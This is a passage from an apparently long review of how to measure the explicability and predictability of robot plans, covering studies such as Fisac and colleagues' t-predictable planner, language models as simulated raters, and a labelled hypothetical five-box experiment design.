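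A model that rates every plan one point too high can still rank them correctly, which is enough for a designer choosing between them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) therefore compared rankings from 14 models with rankings from the participants in five studies of explanations for AI decisions. Agreement varied with both the model and the task, so good results on one kind of question don't justify trusting a model on another. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers can also change with the phrasing of the question, the order of the options, the response format and the person the model is told to imitate.

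### Whose expectation is the average?

Language models may be better at estimating an average than at predicting what one person thinks. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five ratings per reply. The language model o3 had an agreement score of 0.583 with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320 on average, so o3 matched the group's view better than a typical member did. That low score also means that the group's average predicted individual ratings poorly.

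Averaging can also hide errors on individual cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models with human raters of AI behaviour and found correlations of 0.14 to 0.60 for individual samples, depending on the trait. Agreement was much better once the researchers averaged the ratings for each AI model. A planner that gets ratings for one plan at a time would not benefit from this averaging.

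*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving a language model more detail about the person it is supposed to imitate does not make it match that individual. Models' ratings also tend to vary less than people's. In the study by Lockwood and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.72 for the models' ratings and 1.12 for people's.

Averages of human ratings have a similar problem. Suppose ten people work around a bench. Five are sure a robot will pass it on the left, and five are sure it will pass on the right. Each route then has an average expectation of 50%, the same as if all ten had no idea. Whichever way the robot goes, it will surprise five people, and the average does not show which five.

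The car study by Kulkarni and colleagues shows how a model built from majority answers can fit few of the people who gave them. On each of the six questions they kept, between zero and five of the 20 drivers disagreed with the majority. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, only about 7 drivers would have agreed with the majority on all six. Based on the tallies alone, the number could be as low as one.

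Those drivers do seem to have agreed when they marked actual plans. The regression had to make the same prediction for all four people who marked a plan. If Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the 90% figure from individual scores, disagreement among people who saw the same plan can account for no more than about 10% of the variation. Drivers share a highway code and years of practice, but people watching a household robot have no such shared rules. A self-driving car may also be able to use only an average, since it meets thousands of strangers for a few seconds each. A kitchen robot works with the same few people every day, and they care whether it does what they themselves expect.

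## What happens when people must predict the rest of a plan?

A guess about what a robot will do next is easier to interpret than a rating, because the experimenter can check it against what the robot then does. Fisac and colleagues designed a planner and two experiments around such guesses. Participants knew the robot's task, saw the start of its plan and had to predict the rest.

### Why the planner accepts a costly start

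The *t-predictability* of a plan is the probability that an observer who knows the goal correctly infers all the remaining actions after seeing the first t:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | starting state, goal, first t actions)

A t-predictable planner searches all the plans that reach the goal for the one with the highest t-predictability. It can change both the beginning and the end of the plan, so it looks for an ending that is easy to foresee and a beginning that reveals that ending. A legible robot has less freedom because the goal it must signal is already fixed.

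To calculate the probability, Fisac and colleagues assume that the observer expects noisy rationality and that a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The probability of a particular ending is then the probability of the whole plan divided by the total probability of all plans that begin with the same t actions. Each plan's term, exp(−β × cost), splits into a factor for the first t actions and a factor for the rest. All the plans being compared share the same beginning, so the first factor appears in every term and cancels. This leaves:

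t-predictability = exp(−β × cost of the actual completion) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible completions

The cost of the first t actions cancels out. A planner that maximises only this quantity will therefore accept any cost in those actions to reach a position from which one completion looks much better than the others. If t is zero, there are no earlier actions whose cost can cancel, so the planner picks the lowest-cost plan.

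### A longer route that is easier to finish

Here is an example with invented distances. A robot has to visit shelves A, B and C in any order and can stop at the last one. Shelf A is 3 metres from the robot's dock. B and C are each 10 metres from the dock and 8 metres from A, and they are 12 metres apart. The cost is the distance in metres, and β is 1.

| Order | First leg | Remaining distance | Total | Probability of the whole route at the start | Probability of the rest after one stop |
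|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 20 | 23 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 20 | 23 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 16 | 26 | 0.024 | 0.982 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 16 | 26 | 0.024 | 0.982 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.0004 | 0.018 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.0004 | 0.018 |

Both of the shortest routes begin at A, after which the observer has only a 50% chance of guessing whether the robot will go to B or C next. If the robot goes to C first, it travels 3 metres further in total, but visiting A before B is then 4 metres shorter than visiting B before A, so the observer is 98% sure of the rest of the route. A 1-predictable planner therefore starts with C, or with B, since the two cases are symmetrical. With a β of 0.1, the observer would be only 60% sure.

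Now suppose a blocked aisle lengthens the trip from the dock to C to 100 metres. The route C, A, B is then 116 metres long, about five times as long as the shortest route, but its 1-predictability is still 0.982. The planner would not favour B, A, C, even though it is 90 metres shorter.

The choice of t matters too. Before the robot moves, an observer would give C, A, B a probability of only 2.4%, so this is a poor plan for someone who has to commit early. After two stops only one shelf is left, so every route has a 2-predictability of 1 and a planner with t = 2 could pick any of them.

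The sum over completions quickly becomes unwieldy as stops are added, since ten remaining stops have 3,628,800 possible orders. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding up only the most efficient completions, because the less efficient ones contribute very little. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut produced the same plan as the full sum in 242 cases for t = 1 and in 263 for t = 2. Where the plans differed, the shortcut's plan had, on average, 99% of the best possible t-predictability.

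They also apply the idea to continuous movement, where the robot favours the narrower of two passages because it has less room there to vary its path. The maze agent that Lepers and colleagues designed preferred corridors for a similar reason.

### Two hundred people and three robots

For their online experiment, Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 42 who failed attention checks, leaving 200. Participants first practised by guiding a cartoon person round a set of targets along what they thought was the quickest route. They then watched three differently coloured robots that had to visit five or six targets. One robot took the shortest route (t = 0, the "optimal" robot), and the other two used the 1-predictable and 2-predictable planners.

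Everybody worked with all three robots, but each person always saw the same number of stops, either none, one or two, before guessing the rest. They clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected, then watched what the robot did. They repeated this over 15 layouts per robot, which gave them plenty of chances to learn how it behaved.

The researchers chose layouts where the three planners produced different routes and the calculated gains in predictability were largest. This is a sensible way to test whether the method can work, but the improvement would probably be smaller in an ordinary room.

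The researchers scored the guesses by error rate and by edit distance. The error rate counts a guess as wrong unless the whole order is right. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the guess into the true order, so swapping the last two targets gives a smaller distance than reversing the whole order. The two scores showed a similar pattern, and the researchers ran their statistical tests on edit distance.

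People who had seen no stops predicted the optimal robot best, and people who had seen one stop predicted the 1-predictable robot best (p < 0.001 against each alternative). People who had seen two stops predicted the 2-predictable robot better than the optimal one (p < 0.001), but its lead over the 1-predictable robot was not significant (p = 0.56). Fisac and colleagues conclude that accuracy is highest when t equals the number of stops people have seen. Their tests support this for zero and one stops, but for two stops they show only that people predicted more accurately when the robot planned for predictability than when it planned for distance.

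The model predicted well which guesses people would find hard. Across layouts, robots and numbers of observed stops, its calculated probability of a correct guess had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of people who guessed correctly (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). The researchers set β to 1 beforehand rather than tuning it to fit the results. Part of the correlation may arise because five targets allow 120 possible orders at the start, 24 after one stop and 6 after two, so even random guesses would be right more often after more stops. Calculating the correlation separately for each number of observed stops would be a stricter test. With the optimal robot, however, people's accuracy after two stops was not significantly different from their accuracy after one (p = 0.11).

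### Easy to finish, odd to begin

After two stops, people could complete the 2-predictable robot's route better than the optimal robot's. Some described the 2-predictable route as "easy to predict", while others called it "misleading" or remarked on its "weird starting points". They had watched the first two stops without having to guess them, so they were not complaining about wrong guesses there. A plan with an inexplicable beginning and a predictable end should produce this mixture of accurate guesses and puzzled comments. Of the experiments discussed so far, this one comes closest to showing that the same people can find a plan predictable but not explicable.

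The group that saw no stops provides a second piece of evidence, though Fisac and colleagues do not use it for this purpose. Its members had to guess the whole order in advance, so their guesses record what they expected. Those guesses were significantly further from the 2-predictable robot's routes than from the optimal robot's. The routes that this group had not expected were therefore easier for another group to finish after seeing two stops. The edit distance between a guess and the robot's route is also close to the distance on which Sreedharan and colleagues base their explicability score, but it isn't the same measure. A person may find several routes acceptable but can enter only one, so a wrong guess doesn't mean that the route seemed strange.

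The evidence that participants were puzzled is weak. They did not rate their surprise on a scale but wrote brief comments about each robot at the end. The paper quotes a selection of these comments and does not report how many people found the start odd. "Misleading" might also mean that the first stops suggested the wrong ending, which would be a failure of prediction.

Participants' comments on the other two robots are a further reason for caution. Those who had seen one or two stops compared the optimal robot to "a dysfunctional computer" and the 1-predictable robot, which they called "sensible", to "a logical and rational human". Yet the optimal robot took the shorter routes, and these participants had just practised looking for quick ones. One suspected that the optimal robot might be the most efficient but had no way of telling. People seem to have blamed the robot's logic for their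 own wrong guesses. If so, a researcher who asks whether a plan is sensible in order to measure explicability can end up measuring predictability.

After every nine trials, participants said which robot they would rather work with. Those who had seen two stops preferred both predictable robots to the optimal one, with no significant difference between those two robots (p = 0.29). The paper nevertheless says that this group preferred the 1-predictable robot despite performing better with the 2-predictable one. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results do not establish that people preferred a robot they predicted less well.

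The paper's report of the final rankings also contains what must be a slip. It says that people who had seen one target ranked the optimal robot above the 1-predictable robot, then that the same group tended to prefer the 1-predictable robot. The first statement fits the group that had seen no targets, and the chart's caption confirms that this group preferred the optimal robot. With the slip corrected, the final rankings favour the 1-predictable robot less clearly than the earlier votes did. Among people who had seen one target, its lead over the optimal robot was significant in the votes (p < 0.001) but not in the final ranking (p = 0.27). Each person voted repeatedly but ranked only once, so the ranking was less likely to detect a difference.

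### Acting on a prediction

In the second experiment, people could fail at a task if they guessed wrong about where a robot was going. Fourteen people from the Berkeley community used a smartphone to steer a small toy robot while a larger autonomous robot visited five "power sources" projected on the floor. The third, fourth and fifth sources it reached had sensors, and the participant had to drive the toy robot to each of these sources in time to jam its sensor.

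Each person did four trials with the optimal planner and four with the 1-predictable one. The four layouts came from the online experiment. This time the researchers balanced them, including some on which online participants had been more accurate with the optimal planner and some on which they had been more accurate with the 1-predictable planner.

People completed more trials successfully with the 1-predictable robot (p < 0.001) and more often jammed the sensors in the right order (p < 0.01). Twelve of the 14 preferred working with it, and their ratings of the collaboration were 0.87 points higher on average.

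The jamming order is a looser measure of prediction than the clicks. A participant could revise a guess after seeing the robot's second stop, or might take the nearest sensor first for convenience. People may also have preferred the 1-predictable robot because they won more often with it. Still, the study shows that predictability can help someone get a job done, which is the usual reason for wanting it. The study adds little evidence about explicability because the researchers left out the 2-predictable robot, whose plans began strangely.

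### When a surprise rating counts wrong guesses

The revised version of the maze study by Lepers and colleagues covers 20 people and includes a rating of surprise. After seven mazes with one agent, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Over seven mazes, the 19 people in the analysis of errors made an average of 9.7 wrong guesses with the agent designed to be predictable, 16.4 with the agent that had fixed preferences and 30.5 with the agent that chose at random among the best moves.

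| Agent | "Easy to anticipate" | Decisions "generally logical" | Some decisions "surprised me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random among best moves | 3.75 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| Fixed preferences | 4.85 | 5.80 | 5.10 |
| Designed to be predictable | 5.35 | 5.25 | 4.50 |

The predictable agent had the lowest average rating for surprise, even though participants remarked on its surprising first choices. The differences in surprise were not significant, and even their direction doesn't suggest that the scale picked up strange first choices. This is probably because the statement participants rated covers every decision in seven mazes. A person who has just guessed 30 moves wrongly has been surprised many times, so one odd choice near the start of a maze adds little to the rating.

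A ranking at the end of the study had a similar problem. Participants ordered the agents from "most logical" to "most unexpected", which puts reasonableness and expectation on a single scale. The results were almost the same as when participants ranked the agents by how easy the agents were to anticipate. Eleven people put the predictable agent first in each ranking.

The individual guesses are more informative. With the predictable agent, people made most of their mistakes near the beginning, where the agent had to choose between routes. After an unexpected move, they took longer over their next few guesses and sometimes got them wrong, even where the next move was certain under the model. Some said they were thinking several moves ahead and could not correct themselves in time. In corridors, many people responded within 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a considered reaction to the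 agent's latest position. They had evidently planned those key presses in advance.

The formula for t-predictability does not account for this delay. A surprising start that should have made the rest of the plan obvious may not help if the robot acts again before the person has recovered from the surprise.

### What newer studies ask people to predict

More recent experiments also use prediction tasks, but usually to test a forecasting program or an explanation. Their participants often know less about the goal or more about the agent's rules than Fisac and colleagues' participants did.

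Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, showed 25 people the first 20 steps of another person's play in a simple grid game and asked them to predict the next five. The players had been acting out routines such as patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Participants saw only the first 20 steps, so a wrong answer could mean that they had misread the aim or that they knew the aim but not the next move. Misreading the aim would be a failure of legibility, and only not knowing the next move despite knowing the aim would count against predictability as defined here.

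Jha and colleagues compared these guesses with those of a system that writes short programs to explain the behaviour it has seen, then runs the most likely ones to predict the players' next moves. On average, the system was about as accurate as people. It was better than people at predicting repetitive rules such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but much worse at predicting the clockwise patrol and the collecting of pink blocks. A robot that used such a system in place of a human observer could therefore choose behaviour that the system predicts well but people don't, despite their similar average scores.

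An explanation can make an agent easier to predict without changing its plan. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rescue robot that moves east. Its next action depends on whether it is going to clear rubble or search an unexplored room. Their method approximates the robot's behaviour with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, and a language model turns the relevant rules into a sentence or two. People predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations. Fisac and colleagues' planner removes this kind of ambiguity by changing the route, which makes the route less efficient but works where nobody can hear or read an explanation.

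*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a before-and-after design to a language model, which the instructions call a "robot". Participants see its answer to one question and guess whether it will answer yes or no to a related one, first without an explanation of its reasoning and then with one. They rate their confidence each time. They are told to guess the robot's answer even if they think it is wrong or unreasonable, which separates prediction from approval much better than asking whether a plan makes sense.

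In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people see a moment from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree that plays the game, then work out which action the tree selects. Because they can see the tree's rules, a correct answer shows that they can follow those rules, not that they could anticipate the tree's actions from watching it play.

The task in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) resembles prediction but tests legibility, since someone may know which door a robot is heading for without being able to list what it will do on the way. A warehouse robot describes its plan a piece at a time, and people choose which of three goals it has. With the best way of ordering the pieces, they were right 85% of the time after hearing about two actions.

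The 16 participants in *CoRI* (2025), a study of robots that work in contact with a person's body, rated the statement "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action". Their ratings show how predictable the robot seemed, but not how well they could predict it. The impression still matters because a nervous person may flinch or pull away. *I See What You Did There* (Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the ability to predict a robot's actions from the impression that it is predictable. In the study's videos, a robot reacted to something that viewers either could or could not see. When viewers could not see the cause, they rated the robot as less predictable and less competent, and the lower predictability ratings partly accounted for the lower competence ratings. The insults that participants in Fisac and colleagues' study aimed at the optimal robot fit this pattern.

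*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) questions the calculation's assumption that the observer and the robot agree on what a plan should minimize. For Fisac and colleagues this was distance, and their participants had just learned in practice trials to look for the quickest route. People watching a robot in a hospital or a kitchen get no such training. The paper proposes using demonstrations, and the corrections people make while the robot is moving, to estimate what they expect. It would then test the estimates in new situations by measuring how surprised people say they are, how accurately they anticipate the robot, and how often they step in to stop it.

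## How can one experiment measure the two separately?

To measure explicability and predictability separately, an experiment has to vary both and ask about each at the right moment. The studies described so far each did part of this.

| Study | What varied | Question | When | What the answers mainly reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Direct or wide reach | How well did the movement match your expectation? | After the movement | Explicability |
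| Zhang and colleagues | Lowest-cost or modified planner | Which task does this action serve? | During the plan | Comprehension and some predictability |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Lowest-cost or explicable planner | Was this action explicable? | After the plan | Explicability, preference or both |
| *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* | Number of good alternative routes | How surprising is this plan? | With the whole plan in view | Explicability, possibly predictability |
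| *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* | Kind of behaviour and setting | Does this plan fit the definition? | After a written description | Understanding of the definition |
| Fisac and colleagues | Planner and number of stops shown | In what order will the robot visit the rest? | Before the rest of the plan | Predictability, or prior expectation if no stops shown |
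| Lepers and colleagues | Type of agent | Which way will it move next? | Before each move | Predictability |
| Lepers and colleagues | Type of agent | Did some decisions surprise you? | After seven mazes | Both |
| Schadenberg and colleagues | Whether viewers could see what the robot reacted to | How predictable is the robot? | After the video | Impression of predictability |

None of these studies tested all four combinations of an expected or unexpected beginning with an ending that was easy or hard to foresee. Participants in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* judged both properties, but for different plans, so we can't tell from their answers whether a plan had one property without the other.

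### When two measures agree too closely

Two measures meant to capture different properties should not agree too closely. Psychologists call this *discriminant validity*. *Convergent validity* means that different ways of measuring the same property do agree. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for both by measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

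In a hypothetical experiment, researchers show people 60 robot plans and measure explicability and predictability with one rating and one task each. For explicability, people rate how well each plan matched their expectations. In the task, they say what plan they expect before seeing the robot's plan, and the researchers score how close the two are. For predictability, people rate how easy each plan was to foresee. In the task, they see the start of the plan and guess the rest.

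| | Explicability rating | Predictability rating | Explicability task | Predictability task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability rating | (0.85) | | | |
| Predictability rating | 0.78 | (0.82) | | |
| Explicability task | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Predictability task | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 | (0.84) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely each measure's results agree when a second group of people repeats it. The explicability rating has a correlation of 0.78 with the predictability rating but only 0.35 with the explicability task, which is meant to measure the same property. People's ratings therefore seem to depend less on the property they are asked about than on something the two ratings share, such as a general impression of the robot.

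Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the ratings, this gives 0.78 ÷ √(0.85 × 0.82), or 0.93, so the two ratings are nearly interchangeable. For the tasks, the corrected figure is only 0.27. Researchers who used only ratings would probably conclude that explicable plans are almost always predictable, while those who used only tasks would find a weak relationship. The matrix can't show which method is at fault.

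These correlations are across plans, using each plan's average score. Any two ratings would correlate across people even if the plans differed in only one property, because some people rate everything generously.

If nearly all the explicable plans in a study are also easy to predict, even perfect measures of the two properties will correlate strongly. Researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of plans that are explicable and predictable, only explicable, only predictable, and neither. A strong correlation then suggests that the measures overlap or that the plans did not differ as intended.

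In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, people rated their interactions with human and robotic partners on scales from unpredictable to predictable and from disturbing to helpful. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated, with a gamma of 0.779. Gamma compares pairs of ratings and ignores ties, so the two scales put about 89% of the remaining pairs in the same order. The ratings still differed for the robotic partner, which had a median of 1 for predictability and 0 for helpfulness. The human partners had a median of −1 for both.

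This could be a failure of discriminant validity: people may have used both scales to rate how much they liked a partner. Or a partner whose movements are easy to predict may be more helpful. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but a separate test of how well people could predict each partner would help.

### Seeming predictable and being predictable

A study of an industrial robot arm shows how much people's ability to predict a robot can differ from their impressions of it. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to predict which of six targets the arm was moving toward. A screen on the robot showed simple eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or no cue. Participants chose a target on a tablet as soon as they could, and choosing sooner left them more time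 for a memory task.

The researchers recorded the speed and accuracy of the predictions, tracked participants' eye movements, and asked how much they trusted the robot and how often they had used the cues. The results did not all point the same way:

- **Speed:** In the last of three blocks of trials, people took 3.92 seconds on average with eyes, 3.95 with arrows and 4.18 with no cue. These differences were not significant.
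- **Gaze:** People who saw the eyes looked at the correct target earlier than people without cues.
- **Reported use:** Of the 28 people who had cues, 20 said they had never or only sometimes used them. Yet those who looked at the cues more made faster predictions.
- **Trust:** Accuracy improved during the first block, but trust was lower at the end of it than before the experiment. Trust then rose after the second block, in which the researchers had made the cues misleading in two trials.

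People got better at predicting the robot during the first block, but someone who measured only trust might have concluded that it was becoming harder to predict. The researchers suggest that growing familiarity with the arm's motion may have affected people's trust.

When asked about errors, 11 participants said the arm's movement was faulty because it didn't seem to go straight to the target. Yet average accuracy in the last block was above 90% in all three groups. Some people may therefore have found the movement strange even though they could predict where it would end. This is only a hint, because the researchers did not ask what movement participants had expected.

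Recording participants' confidence is also useful because it distinguishes people who are unsure from people who are certain but wrong. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watch ten short videos of a robot moving near people. After each video, they predict what the robot will do next from options such as turning left, stopping or letting a pedestrian go first. They then rate, from 1 to 7, their confidence in the prediction and their trust in the robot to move safely around people. The study does not measure explicability, because a person can trust a robot to move safely and still find its route odd.

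Surprise ratings come closer to explicability. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), participants read about household robots, rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. A request for an explanation could therefore serve as a second measure of explicability in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. This use would need testing, because people may also ask for an explanation when they want to know what the robot will do next.

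### Five boxes

The following experiment and its results are invented for illustration. A robot takes five boxes, one at a time, from a central store to five rooms. All the rooms are the same distance from the store, and the robot returns after each delivery, so the order of deliveries does not affect the total time or distance. One box is blue, one is yellow and three are white.

Participants first watch several videos to learn how the robot works. It always delivers the coloured boxes before the white ones. Half the participants see it deliver blue before yellow every time, and the other half see yellow before blue. If the white boxes have numbers, the robot delivers them in numerical order. If they don't, all delivery orders are equally common.

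In the test video, the robot delivers blue, then yellow, then the three white boxes. Within each half, some participants see numbered white boxes and others see plain ones.

| | White boxes numbered | White boxes plain |
|---|---|---|
| Learned blue before yellow | Explicable, predictable | Explicable, hard to predict |
| Learned yellow before blue | Inexplicable, predictable | Inexplicable, hard to predict |

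The same video is explicable to one group and inexplicable to another because only the participants' mental models differ. Differences in the robot's speed, route or plan cost therefore can't explain why the groups answer differently. The colours also carry little meaning, so participants are unlikely to prefer one order over the other.

*POPKI*, a study of how people judge surprise, also established expectations first. Its 84 participants watched a few videos of an agent's typical behaviour, then rated from 0 to 100 how much expected and unexpected outcomes surprised them.

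The five-box experiment would ask its questions in this order:

1. Before the robot moves, participants arrange the boxes in the order they expect and mark any that they think could change places.
2. After the second delivery, the video pauses. Participants choose the next box, then the order of all three remaining boxes, and say how confident they are in each answer.
3. After the last delivery, they rate their surprise at the first two deliveries and, separately, at the last three.
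4. They say whether they would have preferred a different order.
5. They say whether they can think of a good reason for the robot's order.

The first answer shows whether the training worked and gives a measure of explicability that doesn't depend on a rating. Participants need to mark interchangeable boxes because someone who would accept several orders can enter only one. Researchers can then compare the robot's plan with the nearest one the participant would accept. For participants who learned the rules, the robot's plan is an exact match if they expected blue first and one swap away if they expected yellow first. These results are the same whether or not the white boxes have numbers, so the score does not also measure predictability.

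When the video pauses, the same three boxes remain in every condition. With plain boxes, someone who guesses has a one in three chance of naming the next box and a one in six chance of naming the order of all three. With numbered boxes, anyone who still trusts the rule can get both right.

### Two possible sets of results

The next table shows average surprise at the first two deliveries, on a scale from 0 to 10, in two invented outcomes. Only the first outcome would separate explicability from predictability.

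| Condition | Correct guesses of the remainder | Surprise, outcome 1 | Surprise, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable, numbered | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Explicable, plain | 17% | 1 | 5 |
| Inexplicable, numbered | 90% | 7 | 5 |
| Inexplicable, plain | 17% | 7 | 8 |

In the first outcome, the numbers on the boxes strongly affect participants' guesses but not their surprise ratings. What participants learned about the colours strongly affects their surprise ratings but hardly affects their guesses. Each measure therefore mainly reflects one property. The inexplicable plan with numbered boxes shows this most clearly, because participants find it surprising but can nearly always predict how it will end.

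In the second outcome, surprise rises by an average of 3.5 points when the start is unexpected, and by the same amount when the white boxes are plain. But the numbers on the white boxes should not affect how surprising the first two deliveries are. Participants who guessed the ending wrongly probably let that experience influence their rating of the beginning. The rating would then measure both properties, even though the question mentions only one.

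A single question about the whole plan would make this problem more likely, so participants answer separate questions about the first two deliveries and the last three. Their surprise at the last three should depend on whether the boxes are numbered, since most participants with plain boxes will have guessed the order wrong.

Confidence could reveal an effect that the guesses miss. Suppose a participant is 90% sure of the learned rules and gives a 10% chance to the possibility that the robot chooses at random. Under the rules, the expected start has a probability of 99% and the reversed start 1%. A robot choosing at random would begin with any particular pair of boxes, in a particular order, 5% of the time. The calculation in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, with the probabilities updated after the first two deliveries, then gives these results:

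| Start | Belief that the robot follows the rules | Confidence in the order 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Reversed | 64% | 70% |

The participant would correctly guess 1, 2, 3 after either start, but would be much less confident after the reversed one. This drop in confidence would be evidence that people find a robot somewhat harder to predict once it has done something inexplicable, not that the measures are faulty. Comparing reversed and expected starts for numbered boxes would directly test for this effect.

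### How one question can affect the next

Asking people for a prediction may change how surprised they feel later. Someone who has committed to an answer may be more surprised when it is wrong, or may be less surprised because they considered several possibilities while choosing. Either effect could be strongest with plain boxes, where about five in six guesses about the whole remainder are wrong, and could make the surprise ratings look like the second outcome above.

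To check whether the questions affect the surprise ratings, researchers can add a group that sees the same video, with a pause of the same length, but answers no questions until it ends. This group also has to skip the first question, because it asks for a prediction too. If the group's surprise ratings follow the same pattern across the four conditions as the other participants' ratings, the questions probably didn't create that pattern. If asking for predictions raises surprise by the same amount in all four conditions, the comparisons between them still hold.

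The extra group doubles the number of conditions from four to eight. With 32 people in each (256 in total), the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.35 standard deviations between people who made predictions and those who did not. It would take about four times as many people to detect a difference of that size between the effect of being asked to predict with plain boxes and the effect with numbered boxes. A small study could therefore easily miss this second difference, which is the more important problem here.

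Researchers can also infer predictions without asking for them. *Do You See What I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports four experiments in which 155 people watched videos of a humanoid robot. When asked where a ball was, the robot pointed to one of two containers. Before it answered, someone drew a curtain in front of it and moved the ball. Participants had to judge whether the robot knew about the move. The researchers inferred each participant's prediction from which of the robot's arms the participant looked at before the robot pointed.

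This method avoids drawing attention to the prediction, but it loses a lot of data. In one practice trial, only 22 of 60 participants looked at either arm in time. People who look early may also differ from those who don't, perhaps by being more confident.

In the five-box design, participants answer the preference and justification questions last because those questions are likely to affect their surprise ratings. A participant who has thought of a good reason for starting with blue may no longer remember how odd it seemed. However, rating their surprise first may influence what participants say they prefer. Researchers who care about preference as much as surprise could ask another group about preference first.

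### Learning from one trial to the next

Showing each participant all four conditions would require fewer people, but they learn quickly, so what they learn in one condition could affect their predictions in the next. Thellman and Ziemke repeated the ball task five times with a robot whose vision differed from a person's. Some participants were shown a robot that could apparently see through a solid curtain, and others one that could not see through a transparent curtain. Participants' predictions were correct 26% of the time in the first trial, then 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% in the next four.

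Most of the improvement came after participants saw the robot answer once. At first they did worse than chance, because many expected the robot to see as a person would. By the second trial, their mental models had apparently begun to change, so a plan might be inexplicable on the first trial but explicable on the second.

Telling participants about the robot's abilities worked less reliably. In another experiment, participants who read a description before each of three tasks predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who did not, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.106). The description helped significantly when the robot could see through a solid curtain. This suggests that participants in the five-box study should see how the robot behaves instead of just reading a description of the rules.

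Each participant should see only one test video, because after one reversed start they would know that the robot sometimes breaks its rule. If researchers need several trials from each person, they can vary the order and analyse the first trial separately. Learning affects opinions as well as predictions. In the online experiment by Fisac and colleagues, people's preferences among the three robots changed significantly over the trials, and the changes depended on the robot and on how many stops participants saw.

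### Who counts as having understood

Online studies often exclude people who seem not to have understood the instructions. This is reasonable, but a filter based on questions about expectations can remove people whose answers the study needs.

In the first study in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, the researchers filtered out 12 responses from people who, when asked what plan they expected on each map, did not describe a straight line. They did this to make sure that everyone judged the robot against a similar expected plan. But some of the 12 may have understood the instructions and expected something else, so the results apply only to people who shared the researchers' idea of a sensible route.

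The filter in the second study had a more serious problem. Participants had learned that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something they did not know about. The researchers asked what it was doing and kept only those who gave the intended answers, which were coffee or mail on one map and coffee on the other. This excluded anyone who thought the robot was doing something else. Under the paper's definition, those people found the plan inexplicable. The filter removed only six people in total, but it could have made both plans look more explicable than they were.

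In the five-box study, the filter questions should be about facts, such as how many boxes the robot carries at once, and should come before the test video. Researchers should keep participants who expected an unusual order, so they can check whether each person's surprise depends on how far the robot's plan was from the one that person expected. This tests explicability better than assuming that everyone learned the same rule.

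### When plans cannot have equal costs

In most realistic settings, explicable and predictable plans differ in length. An inexplicable route is often a detour, and a long plan gives people more chances to make a wrong prediction. Participants may rate a long plan as surprising because they are bored, or judge it only by its length.

Researchers can separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of surprise by including long routes that people expect and short routes that they don't. People will expect a detour if the map shows that a corridor is closed. They may be surprised when the robot takes a shortcut through a door they believe is locked. Comparing these cases with ordinary detours would show how much of the surprise comes from length.

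Researchers can also match two plans on a calculated explicability score. For the second study in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, the researchers restricted the robot's movements so that the two plans scored 0.9912 and 0.9903. The match depends on assumptions about what participants believe, so the researchers would still need to ask participants what they expected.

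Smaller details of a route can mislead people too. Fisac and colleagues discarded some layouts in which the robot came close to a target without visiting it. A participant might have found this strange or taken it as a clue to the robot's next stop, and it would have been hard to tell which reaction had affected their answers.

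## Does it matter which property a planner optimises?

An engineer who can measure explicability and predictability separately still has to decide which one a robot should plan for. The choice changes the robot's route and can determine whether it finishes its job.

### One framework, several rewards

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model for planning when actions have uncertain results. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability that an action in one state will lead to another state, and a reward for each step. The planner looks for the way of choosing actions that earns the most reward on average.

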